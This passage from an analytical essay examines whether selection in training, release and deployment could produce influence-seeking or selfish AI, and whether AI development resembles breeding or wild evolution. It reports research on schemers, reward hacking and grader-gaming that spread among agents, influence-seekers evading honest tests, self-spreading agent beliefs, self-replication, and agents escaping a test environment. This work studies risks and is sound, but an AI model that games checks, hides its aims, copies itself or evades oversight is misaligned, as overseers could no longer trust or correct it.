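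In his account, influence-seekers at first behave well. They provide useful services, earn money for their owners and give sensible advice so that more people consult them. Their incentives change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a series of failures, in which each system that stops cooperating makes things worse for the rest. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

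Christiano has doubts about this argument. He says he doesn't know how often training will come across influence-seeking policies. He is also somewhat reassured that training gradually modifies policies that already succeed, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour early, while influence-seeking is still too crude to earn a good score. But he notes that a later, more capable system may still have an imperfect idea of its goal, and making it slightly more influence-seeking could then improve its score as much as slightly improving that idea. He concludes that influence-seeking is very plausible by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers seriously tried to prevent it. He adds that any precise story of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

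### Where the argument stops being goal-free

Christiano's examples of influence-seekers are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Organisms include wheat, which doesn't produce good bread in order to get sown, so the list makes the category look broader than the argument allows. A policy that performs well because performance brings influence must represent influence, or something close to it, as an aim, so it has a goal.

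The argument therefore applies to a population of goal-free services only if influence-seekers can arise in it. Selection could make that happen in small steps.

The maker of a note-taking service might automatically keep whichever version loses the fewest customers. One version reminds people how many notes they have stored when they open the cancellation page. The next sends the reminder earlier, to people who have stopped logging in. A third predicts which message will work on which customer. Each of these is still a routine attached to one task. A fourth version uses the same predictions in everything it does, including what it recommends and how it words a summary, and picks whichever action makes cancellation least likely. This version represents its own continued use as an aim. The change from the third version to the fourth can be no bigger than the earlier ones, and it can happen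 without anyone asking for it.

Selection favours the fourth version only if a general aim does better than a set of habits. Suppose customers think about leaving for twenty equally common reasons. A habit that deals with one reason can help in only 5% of cases, while a system that looks for whatever will keep the customer can help in all of them, and also when a new reason comes up. If the reasons never change, twenty habits would do just as well and would probably use less computing power, so the pressure for efficiency that Drexler described would favour the habits. Services that face varied and changing situations are therefore more likely to develop a general aim. An assistant that manages someone's business is more likely to do so than a translator.

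### Different motives that fit the same selection

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the behavioral selection model, which it summarises in *Fitness-Seekers*. In this model, an AI system contains patterns of thought that compete to shape its behaviour. A pattern affects the system's actions, which affect how much reward the system gets in training and whether developers decide to use it. Those results determine how much the pattern will shape behaviour after release. Every pattern gains or loses influence this way, whatever it is about.

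AIs with very different motives can perform equally well. For example, three AI translators might produce the same excellent sentence. The first is a fitness-seeker, which wants to be selected or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as a high score. The second is a schemer, which translates well to gain influence that would later let it do something it wants. The third is what Redwood Research calls a kludge, a mixture of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour, such as a liking for clear prose and a dislike of errors. A goal-free translator would be a kludge whose motives concern only the sentence itself.

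Since the three behave alike, selection on behaviour can't separate them. Which one appears depends on which is easiest to produce by training. Redwood Research argues that a single goal that applies everywhere has an advantage, because training reinforces it in more situations. A schemer must also reason that it should seek fitness only while this serves its long-term goal. It may never use this reasoning during training, so the reasoning could fade and leave a plain fitness-seeker. The simplicity argument seems weaker for a service that does only one job, because a general goal replaces fewer separate habits.

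Fitness-seekers also differ among themselves:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the reinforcement that its present action will receive. In many training methods this is the action's return, the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later ones counting for less.
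- A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the one doing the work after release, and will give up reward to get there.

The first two can be impossible to tell apart in training. If a system takes three actions and receives a single reward of 10 at the end, the undiscounted return on every action is also 10, so both kinds would choose the same actions. Even so, Redwood Research thinks the second could be safer, because taking over anything with a single action would be nearly impossible.

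Only the deployment influence-seeker clearly fits the definition of an influence-seeking pattern. If an episode is one translation, a reward-seeking translator has no aim beyond that translation. It is close to goal-free, although its aim isn't quite the one its users assume.

This difference affects how easily developers can find the problem. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training in an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would reveal itself by setting its reward to the maximum. An influence-seeker would decline, because revealing itself might keep it out of the released product. If developers keep training until nothing shows up in such tests, they may replace reward-seekers with influence-seekers or schemers. They could avoid this by not training against the tests, but then they would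 keep finding misaligned systems they couldn't safely release while competitors moved ahead.

It is unclear how much of this is already happening. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research reports that current systems often write the expected answers directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems in order to score well. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent and its own analysis as speculative. Cheating on a test is also weak evidence of a general motive to score well, because a habit of cheating on one kind of task would look the same. A partial remedy may be "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that it may cheat. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so training is less likely to favour a hidden motive.

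### High reward doesn't guarantee release

One objection is that a pattern can score well in training without gaining influence. Reward changes a model during training, but the model affects the world only if its developer uses it. Companies release only a few of the models they train, and a pattern that earned high reward in a discarded model has gained no influence.

Suppose a company trains 20 candidate models and releases one. If one candidate in 1,000 contains a well-hidden influence-seeker, the chance that the batch contains any is about 2%. Choosing one of the 20 also can't do much to build a complicated trait, because the choice carries only about as much information as four or five yes-or-no decisions, and training makes vastly more adjustments than that. Release decisions can therefore select an influence-seeker that training has already produced, but they would need many generations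 of models to build one.

The objection works well against the claim that any high-scoring pattern will spread, but it has less force against the claim that influence-seekers will. In the behavioral selection model, reward is only one step towards selection, and a pattern can earn high reward without being selected. A reward-seeker that breaks into the scoring system gets the highest possible reward, but the company may notice and discard the model. An influence-seeker would leave the scoring system alone. Redwood Research also points out that some training methods limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Beyond that limit, extra reward brings no extra reinforcement, so a pattern that aimed at reward alone would give up other things for reward that didn't reinforce it further.

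Because there are so few releases, each one also has a large effect. If the one model a company picks contains an influence-seeking pattern, that pattern could soon be running in millions of copies.

### Could an aim spread after release?

The release decision matters less if an aim can arise afterwards and spread from one running copy to another. Redwood Research calls this the instability of fitness-seeking. It considers most fitness-seekers safer than schemers because developers need few resources to satisfy them and because they don't share a goal, so one reward-seeking copy would report another for a reward. But a single copy might take up an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because somebody gave it a very ambitious task. It could then pass the goal to other copies through memory files, chat channels or shared code.

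An agent with a large, long-term goal has a reason to recruit other agents, while an agent that wants a high score on its present task usually doesn't. Large, long-term goals could therefore become common among agents with a shared memory, even if training had never favoured such goals.

In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Redwood Research calls this kind of spread the most plausible way for AIs to become consistently hostile in the near future. It still considers this quite unlikely at present, because current AIs are unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. It gives one case of a trait that did spread after release. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and Redwood Research believes the trait spread through the internet. This is an example of mere spread, since copies of Grok could keep using the name without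 any of them recruiting others.

Redwood Research, in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), expected developers to take this risk more seriously once long-term memory became a central part of AI products. A counter-argument on the piece's Alignment Forum page is that selection among text memories after release is probably less intense and more benign than selection in training, so power-seeking values that training hasn't produced are very unlikely to appear later. Its author accepts that the argument is weaker when developers work hard to prevent such values in training but do nothing about them afterwards. The argument also assumes that the two kinds of selection reward similar things, which may not be true for an agent that copies instructions into a shared file that nobody grades.

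### Chatbot personas that users passed on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes a pattern that had apparently spread among the public. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found people whose chatbot had taken on a character that claimed to have awakened and talked at length about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Most cases began with GPT-4o. She found almost none from before January 2025, and a sharp increase at the start of April.

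Many of these users then worked on their persona's behalf. Some posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Some made "spores", collections of text that let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Others set up forums, or published manifestos explicitly to get the ideas into the training data of later models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a secondary account, reports that personas began to direct such projects in about 30% of cases. That figure covers only cases somebody had already noticed, so it is weak evidence about chatbot users in general.

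Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half of them produced a persona of the same kind. That is some evidence that copied text can carry the pattern. But she thought the main themes had mostly arisen independently, because users were upset to find other people posting what they had believed were their own private insights. If one model gives similar answers to many similar people, the number of cases can rise without any of them causing another. The phenomenon also declined noticeably after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, which would be expected if that model had been producing most of the cases directly. OpenAI brought the model back a few days later, after its users campaigned for it.

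People did the copying. A user quoted by CivAI joked that "We are being used as copy and paste bots". One commenter on Lopez's post objected to the word "parasitic" because people who believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble will naturally post its messages. Describing them as infected, the commenter argued, is like describing Christianity as a text that makes people build churches, without mentioning what Christians believe. Another commenter replied that the claims could spread whether or not they were true. The first answered that we still need to know why people pass on this text and not the hundreds of others they read. This seems right, since some of a persona's traits may spread only because they appear alongside the traits that lead people to share it.

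It is less clear whether the personas were seeking influence. Lopez saw signs of deliberate work by an agent in many cases, but overall she judged the behaviour to be mostly "emergent", meaning that the AI had stumbled on a set of ideas that happens to perpetuate itself. She had few transcripts, so she usually couldn't check whether the user or the chatbot had first suggested a project. The evidence shows that users spread these texts, but not that a persona planned it.

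A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that what spreads, the replicator, is the underlying pattern of information, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then sincerely want peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that selection has shaped to spread aggressively. Knowing the persona's real intentions therefore wouldn't be enough to predict how the pattern behaves.

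The essay applies a principle from the study of parasites to personas. A parasite that passes through long, close contact does better if it keeps its host healthy, while one that spreads through the environment can do more damage and still spread. A persona that depends on a private relationship lasting for months should therefore be fairly gentle. One that gets people to post large amounts of text should be more harmful, because the person has to function only long enough to post it.

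*Persona Parasitology* also predicts that if selection is strong, the personas should split into distinct types suited to different ways of spreading. If they still look much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. The essay acknowledges that small numbers of users and slow generations could delay this split, which makes the test less decisive. People can also mix these texts freely, so a line of personas may never become as stable as a line of parasites.

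### Agents that copy from one another

When AI agents write to the same files, a behaviour can spread between them without a person copying it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents that worked together on 71 mathematical problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. One agent then found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and 27 minutes later the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the trick under competitive pressure.

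This is a clear case of mere spread. The agents were pursuing marks, and the trick became common because it earned marks. Nothing in the trick acted to make more agents use it, so it is more like EURISKO's rule H59 than one of Christiano's influence-seekers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August by the AI evaluation organisation METR, similarly found about 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test. This shows methods spreading among agents that sought a passing result, not a pattern seeking influence for itself.

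Agents can also change in similar ways without copying one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* distinguishes spread between agents from spread that starts in an environment they share, such as a company's code repository. If a misleading file in the repository affects a hundred agents, removing the file should help more than blocking messages between the agents.

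Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is the largest public gathering of agents so far, but it turned out to involve a lot of people. It soon became famous for agents that seemed to have founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to work out which agents were acting alone. The software behind most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is stepping in. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li classed agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced.

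Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li then traced six viral phenomena. Four began with accounts that posted irregularly, one was prompted by the platform's own design, and the last was mixed. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. A technical fault can also disturb an agent's schedule, so irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was involved. But after a shutdown that forced owners to log their agents back in, 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours were irregular posters, as we would expect if people were closely involved with them.

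The agents themselves were poor at keeping a topic going. Li measured how quickly the features of an opening post faded as agents replied to each other, and found a half-life of 0.58 reply levels in threads people had started and 0.72 in autonomous ones. At those rates, about 9% and 15% of the features would remain after two levels. Moltbook is therefore mainly evidence of spread by people.

*MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents, did find that ordinary habits spread to some extent. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, drifted from the character their owners had given them, and adopted the customs of each community. Upvotes therefore seem to act as a selection pressure on what agents write. Given Li's results, some of the extra posting may have come from owners who saw the upvotes and told their agents to post again.

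The clearest example of influence-seeking comes from a laboratory experiment in which researchers created it deliberately. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions that gave an agent a belief and a drive to spread it. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. A language model produced variations on the instructions, and the researchers kept the ones that spread best. They then placed one such agent in a team of six assigned to write software. Other agents often took up the belief, wrote it into their memory files and passed it on, sometimes abandoning their work. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the message about AI supremacy altogether.

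In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation afterwards, so the message could survive only in files. If each meeting passes the message on with probability p, the number of carriers will tend to grow when each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents, or more than five at p = 0.2. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed the message through ten such meetings. The belief often faded while the message kept spreading at the same rate. A message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on the Linux systems they ran on, and a call for AI rights lost its position on rights but kept the invitation to pass it on. The versions that survived were those the next agent was willing to copy, even when they were no longer what the researchers had set out to spread.

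These experiments show that agents can carry a self-spreading aim, but they don't measure how often one would arise without somebody writing it. When the researchers added a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions, the agent became almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, and expect larger and more capable groups of agents to strain such defences more.

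## Is the selection of AI more like wild evolution or like breeding?

In the mind-virus experiments, researchers first selected the instructions, as a breeder would. Which messages spread then depended on what the agents themselves copied, as in wild evolution. It matters which process AI development resembles more, because breeding produced lapdogs, which are much tamer than the wolves that evolved in the wild.

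### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

The best-known case for expecting wolves comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

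Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, even if the system has no selfish motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both, but the fluke intends none of this. Hendrycks says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds the example of AIs that help people build smarter but less interpretable AIs, because people then have less control over what happens inside those new AIs.

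On this definition, a goal-free translation app behaves selfishly when clinics lay off their interpreters. Wheat would count too, since it spread by displacing the plants that used to grow in the same fields. Hendrycks sometimes goes further and writes that selfish AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, but this claim about motives doesn't follow from a definition based on behaviour.

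In support of the first premise, he expects competition to weaken people's control over which AIs spread. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes earn its owner more. Managers check an agent's work carefully at first, then less often as months pass without a mistake. A system that is tightly integrated into daily operations is more likely to be running years later than one that is easy to switch off. Eventually AIs may develop new AIs, and generations could follow each other so quickly that the original designers' intentions stop mattering.

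Hendrycks thinks the trend has already begun. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions are much harder to explain. Large language models then developed abilities their makers hadn't anticipated. At each step, developers gave up some understanding in exchange for performance.

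Evolution also produces cooperation, which the second premise has to account for. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, which makes sense if the others return the favour, but a far more capable AI would gain little from people's favours. Animals also help their relatives. By the standard rule, a gene for helping spreads when r × b > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between a person and an AI, r is roughly zero, so no benefit is large enough, but two copies of the same AI would have an r of 1. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AIs favour one another over us.

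### The reply that AI is domesticated

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's three conditions. They object that breeding meets those conditions too, whereas Hendrycks's evidence for selfishness comes from the wild. Selection in the wild is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight does the choosing, and a drive to survive and obtain resources helps in nearly all circumstances. Breeders, however, can kill dogs that attack people or prevent those dogs from reproducing. As a result, many breeds have become meek and obedient.

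Hendrycks considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection to be of little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they argue that it is decisive for what selection produces.

Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. In their view, AI is domesticated so far, because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself with slight variations and competing in the wild. People also have reasons to discard any system that seems deceitful or power-seeking. But domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

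Competition might still force the breeders to choose badly. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became much safer in a competitive market, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. An AI service may also gain influence gradually without ever causing an event that alarms its customers the way a plane crash does.

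Boudry and Friederich say the analogy with breeding would fail if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and with some variation between copies. This could happen by accident, or a rogue actor could set up a contest for survival. They would expect many generations of this to produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They doubt that highly intelligent AIs would leave their own evolution to blind selection, though, since such systems could plan their successors. People wouldn't control that process either.

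According to their paper, humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Cattle are mostly docile and, like wheat, became extremely numerous because people found them useful. Breeding is therefore a reason to expect goal-free services to stay goal-free, but their influence could still grow large.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion through verbal argument alone. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for a formal model with two simple assumptions. The first is that people will, at least in the early days, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can manage AIs as employers manage staff, for example by making rewards depend on results, and can stop investing in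 AIs that shirk.

Even a tiny model shows what the answer would depend on. Suppose an agent that cuts corners would grow 5% a month faster than an honest rival if nobody noticed. Each month, a fraction d of its customers catch it, and half of those leave. Its growth relative to the rival is then

1.05 × (1 − 0.5d).

If d is 2%, the dishonest agent gains about 4% a month on its rival. If d is 20%, it loses about 5.5%. The two break even when d is about 9.5%, or 4.8% if everyone who catches the agent leaves.

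Customers want an honest agent in every version of this example, but the result also depends on how often they notice when they don't have one, so Cowen's first assumption isn't enough to determine it. Hendrycks expects people to find it harder to judge AIs that know more than they do. Someone would have to measure d in a real market, and it probably varies a lot. A shop owner would quickly notice an agent that lost orders, but might never notice one that recommended a slightly worse supplier.

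### Who controls the copying?

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw almost the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich but are more worried. They separate "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises spontaneously in an open environment. Tierra was an ecosystem in this sense, though an isolated one.

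They think some AI research is moving towards the second kind. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the tests, which are sets of programming problems, and so still determine which agents have descendants. (A version of this essay also appeared as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).)

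Open models are a harder case because anybody can copy and modify them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when users, hobbyists and competitors all select, the result looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that medieval farmers also bred crops and dogs without central control, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. His opponents add that a company may select for docility while the platforms that use its model select for engagement. Boudry accepts that this can do harm but attributes the harm to human aims, as with tobacco companies that made cigarettes more addictive. That is a good answer to the question of who is responsible, but it doesn't make models selected for engagement any less common.

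So far, people do most of the copying. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and another in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. According to the paper, such copying isn't yet a result of evolution but would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

A commenter on one of Boudry's essays offered a more dramatic case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week later. To become feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, the agents would also have had to leave copies that kept varying and reproducing without their owner. Still, a week would give self-copying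 software plenty of time to spread before anyone looked for it.

Attempts to remove such software could make it harder to remove. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the work from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one stray copy in a million can evade detection, and each sweep deletes 99% of the others. If all survivors copy themselves at the same rate between sweeps, the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies rises a hundredfold each time, so the two are equally common after three sweeps. If each sweep deleted only half of the ordinary copies, this would take about twenty sweeps. A more thorough sweep leaves far fewer copies, but it also selects more strongly for evasion unless it deletes every copy.

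Boudry agrees that feral AI would be difficult to stamp out. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic result. A reader of his essay pointed out that feral AIs, like feral dogs, would have tame ancestors. Feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherit traits that breeders selected. Inherited tameness would weaken over many generations if it stopped being useful.

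Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating agents. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators couldn't enforce the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. It proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system around it.

Human control could also weaken inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. However, people supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the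 company's research priorities.

These figures measure who does the work, not who decides which model to keep. On a stud farm, a stable hand can do most of the work while the owner chooses which horses to breed. But if the owner stops visiting the stables, that choice depends on what the stable hand reports. Similarly, developers who rely on AI to test new models could lose much of their control over which model is kept, even if they still make the final decision.

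Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg consider a third possibility, in which humans and the AI they breed evolve as one unit. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines parents' AI devices passing their algorithms to devices assigned to the children, so that each child inherits both genes and AI. Selection could then favour some combinations of the two over others. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg describe this kind of integration as more speculative than AI's immediate safety problems. Human generations take decades, so such selection is too slow to explain how today's services spread.

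### How breeding for a poor measure goes wrong

Someone with complete control over reproduction can still breed the wrong thing. Hendrycks describes an AI trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to go in circles, hitting the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored higher than agents that followed the course.

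He also tells stories about a dog in Paris that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in, and about people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty on them. Cowen asks how often dogs do this and says the cobra story is probably false. The argument doesn't depend on either story, because the same problem appears in simple arithmetic.

Suppose developers score each candidate service by how useful it seems. The score is the sum of the service's real usefulness and an error, which is how much more useful it seems than it is. The two vary independently and follow bell curves with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points, so the score has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. The best of 100 candidates will score about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 points, above average. On average, usefulness and error contribute to this lead in proportion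 to their variances, 16 and 9, so 8 of the points are real usefulness and 4.5 are error.

The developers wanted only the first part but got both. If they derive the next hundred candidates from the winner, they'll select for appearance again. The real share of the gain also shrinks as real improvements run out. Once all the candidates translate almost perfectly, q might have a standard deviation of only 1. The winner would then score about 7.9 points above average, but only 0.8 of those points would be real. This can happen without any candidate deceiving anyone on purpose, and the developers have full control throughout.

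Tests can also miss rare failures. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, or phenotype. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of a million, a test with 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of revealing this. A service that handles a million tasks a day would fail about once a day. Testers would need about 3 million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure in advance.

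Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, judging dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. This is true, but his paper with Friederich mentions that potato breeders, who were equally ignorant of genetics, often ended up with poisonous varieties. A poisonous potato can harm only the people who eat it, whereas a company can give the same faulty model to millions of customers at once.

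Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think breeding AI also differs from breeding animals in what it selects for. Farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't help an animal escape, while developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. Boudry's counterexample is chess software, which now plays far better than any grandmaster and is no harder to control than it was decades ago. Chess is good evidence about bounded services, because a better chess move gives the program no new power outside the game. It is weaker evidence about an agent with access to bank accounts and company servers, because the skills that make such an agent useful could also help it get around restrictions.

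Boudry also argues that a language model that appears to deceive someone has no stake in the outcome, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is true of a single conversation that nobody records, but not when developers train on users' ratings, as Williams and colleagues did with their trip-booking model. Successful deception helped that model's deceptive behaviour to spread, even though the model may not have wanted anything.

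### Can a developer refuse a winner?

A breeder can stop an undesirable trait from spreading by refusing to breed from an animal that has it, even a champion. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI rejected the model before it could cause trouble for customers, which blind selection couldn't have done.

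Shelving a model doesn't necessarily end its line, because developers could still train a successor on its output or reuse its training methods. If they then select the successor for passing the same tests, it may stay within its scope, or it may have failures the tests don't reveal.

There is also evidence that competition limits refusal. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, which is the pressure that Hendrycks described. First place on Epoch AI's index changes hands so often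 that a significant lead may be rare.

Having many breeders may make AI more varied, as Boudry argues, but it also makes refusal less effective. Suppose ten companies each develop a model that customers would love but that fails a safety test. If each company has an independent 90% chance of withholding its model, the chance that all ten are withheld is only about 35%. A rule that binds every company could raise that chance without requiring any of them to be unusually virtuous.

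Competition can also reward caution. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. This fits the aviation comparison, since a company whose agent damages a customer's systems will probably lose business. But better scores are weaker evidence of alignment if developers also select models by those scores, because some of the improvement may be only in how aligned the models appear.

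Developers can also retire a model after release if it runs only on their own servers, but they can't make everyone delete weights they have published. Retirement can still be difficult when the developer controls every copy. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users campaigned to get it back.

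## How do widely used AI services become hard to remove?

OpenAI controlled every copy of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so nothing technical stopped it from withdrawing the model. Leaving a service can be harder for its customers, who may have years of documents stored in it, software built to take its answers in a certain form, and staff who no longer know how to do the work themselves. A customer is locked in if the difficulty and expense of switching outweigh the benefit of a better service.

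How hard a service is to remove also depends on what would replace it. A clinic that uses a translation app could install the next version, move to another supplier, or go back to human interpreters. Installing the next version might take an afternoon, while rebuilding a team of interpreters could take years.

### Returns that grow with the number of users

Some products become more valuable to each user as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns. For example, the economic-history article *path dependence* explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it. A popular AI service can benefit similarly because developers write more tools for it, job applicants already know how to use it, and its income pays for improvements.

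The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled what this does to a market. In his model, people arrive one at a time, choose whichever of two technologies is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Suppose the technologies are AI services A and B, and each gains 0.1 in value for every user it has. For the half of the people who favour A, the services are worth

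A: 10 + 0.1 × (number of A's users)

B: 8 + 0.1 × (number of B's users).

For the other half, the 10 and the 8 are reversed. Someone who favours A will still choose B if B leads by more than 20 users, because a lead of 20 is worth 2 points, which cancels the preference.

The two types arrive in random order, so at first A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. Once either service leads by 21, every later arrival chooses it. This takes 21 × 21 = 441 arrivals on average, but the standard deviation is about 360, so some markets would settle much sooner than others. Each service has a 50% chance of winning, and even an observer who knew everyone's preferences exactly couldn't predict the winner.

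Small early advantages therefore matter a lot. If a phone manufacturer has already installed A for ten people, A's chance of winning rises to 31 in 42, or 74%. A also benefits from loyal users. If those who favour A value B at only 6 to begin with, B needs a lead of 41 to win them over, and A wins about 66% of the time from an even start.

Reversing the result soon becomes expensive. When A's lead first reaches 21, people who favour B prefer A by only 0.1, so a discount on B of slightly more than 0.1 would win them back. After another 1,000 people have chosen A, the discount would have to exceed 100. Arthur concludes that small subsidies can't revive the losing technology, but large ones can switch the whole market to it.

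The winner can also be the worse choice in the long run. Suppose everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 8, but each person who chooses A raises its value by 0.1, while each person who chooses B raises its value by 0.2. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, and so on. After 100 people, A is worth 20 to the next user. B would have been worth 28 if the same 100 people had chosen it, but each of them valued A more when they chose.

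These results hold only if the gains keep growing. If they level off, the two technologies can share the market. If popularity makes a technology more expensive, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams run out, the market in Arthur's model settles near an even split. AI services may show some of this effect, because their users compete for scarce computing power. A translator also doesn't become much more useful to one clinic when other clinics use it. Increasing returns are probably stronger for a platform that runs agents, since other companies write the tools those agents need.

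### Do worse products really win?

Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the 1870s to stop his typewriter from jamming, and Remington produced about 1,000 of the machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers adopted it. Arthur calls QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" for modern typing and mentions reports that the Dvorak keyboard of 1932 is 35% faster.

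The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard was weak and that August Dvorak himself seemed to have been involved in a US Navy study that favoured it. In a 1956 US government test, typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice.

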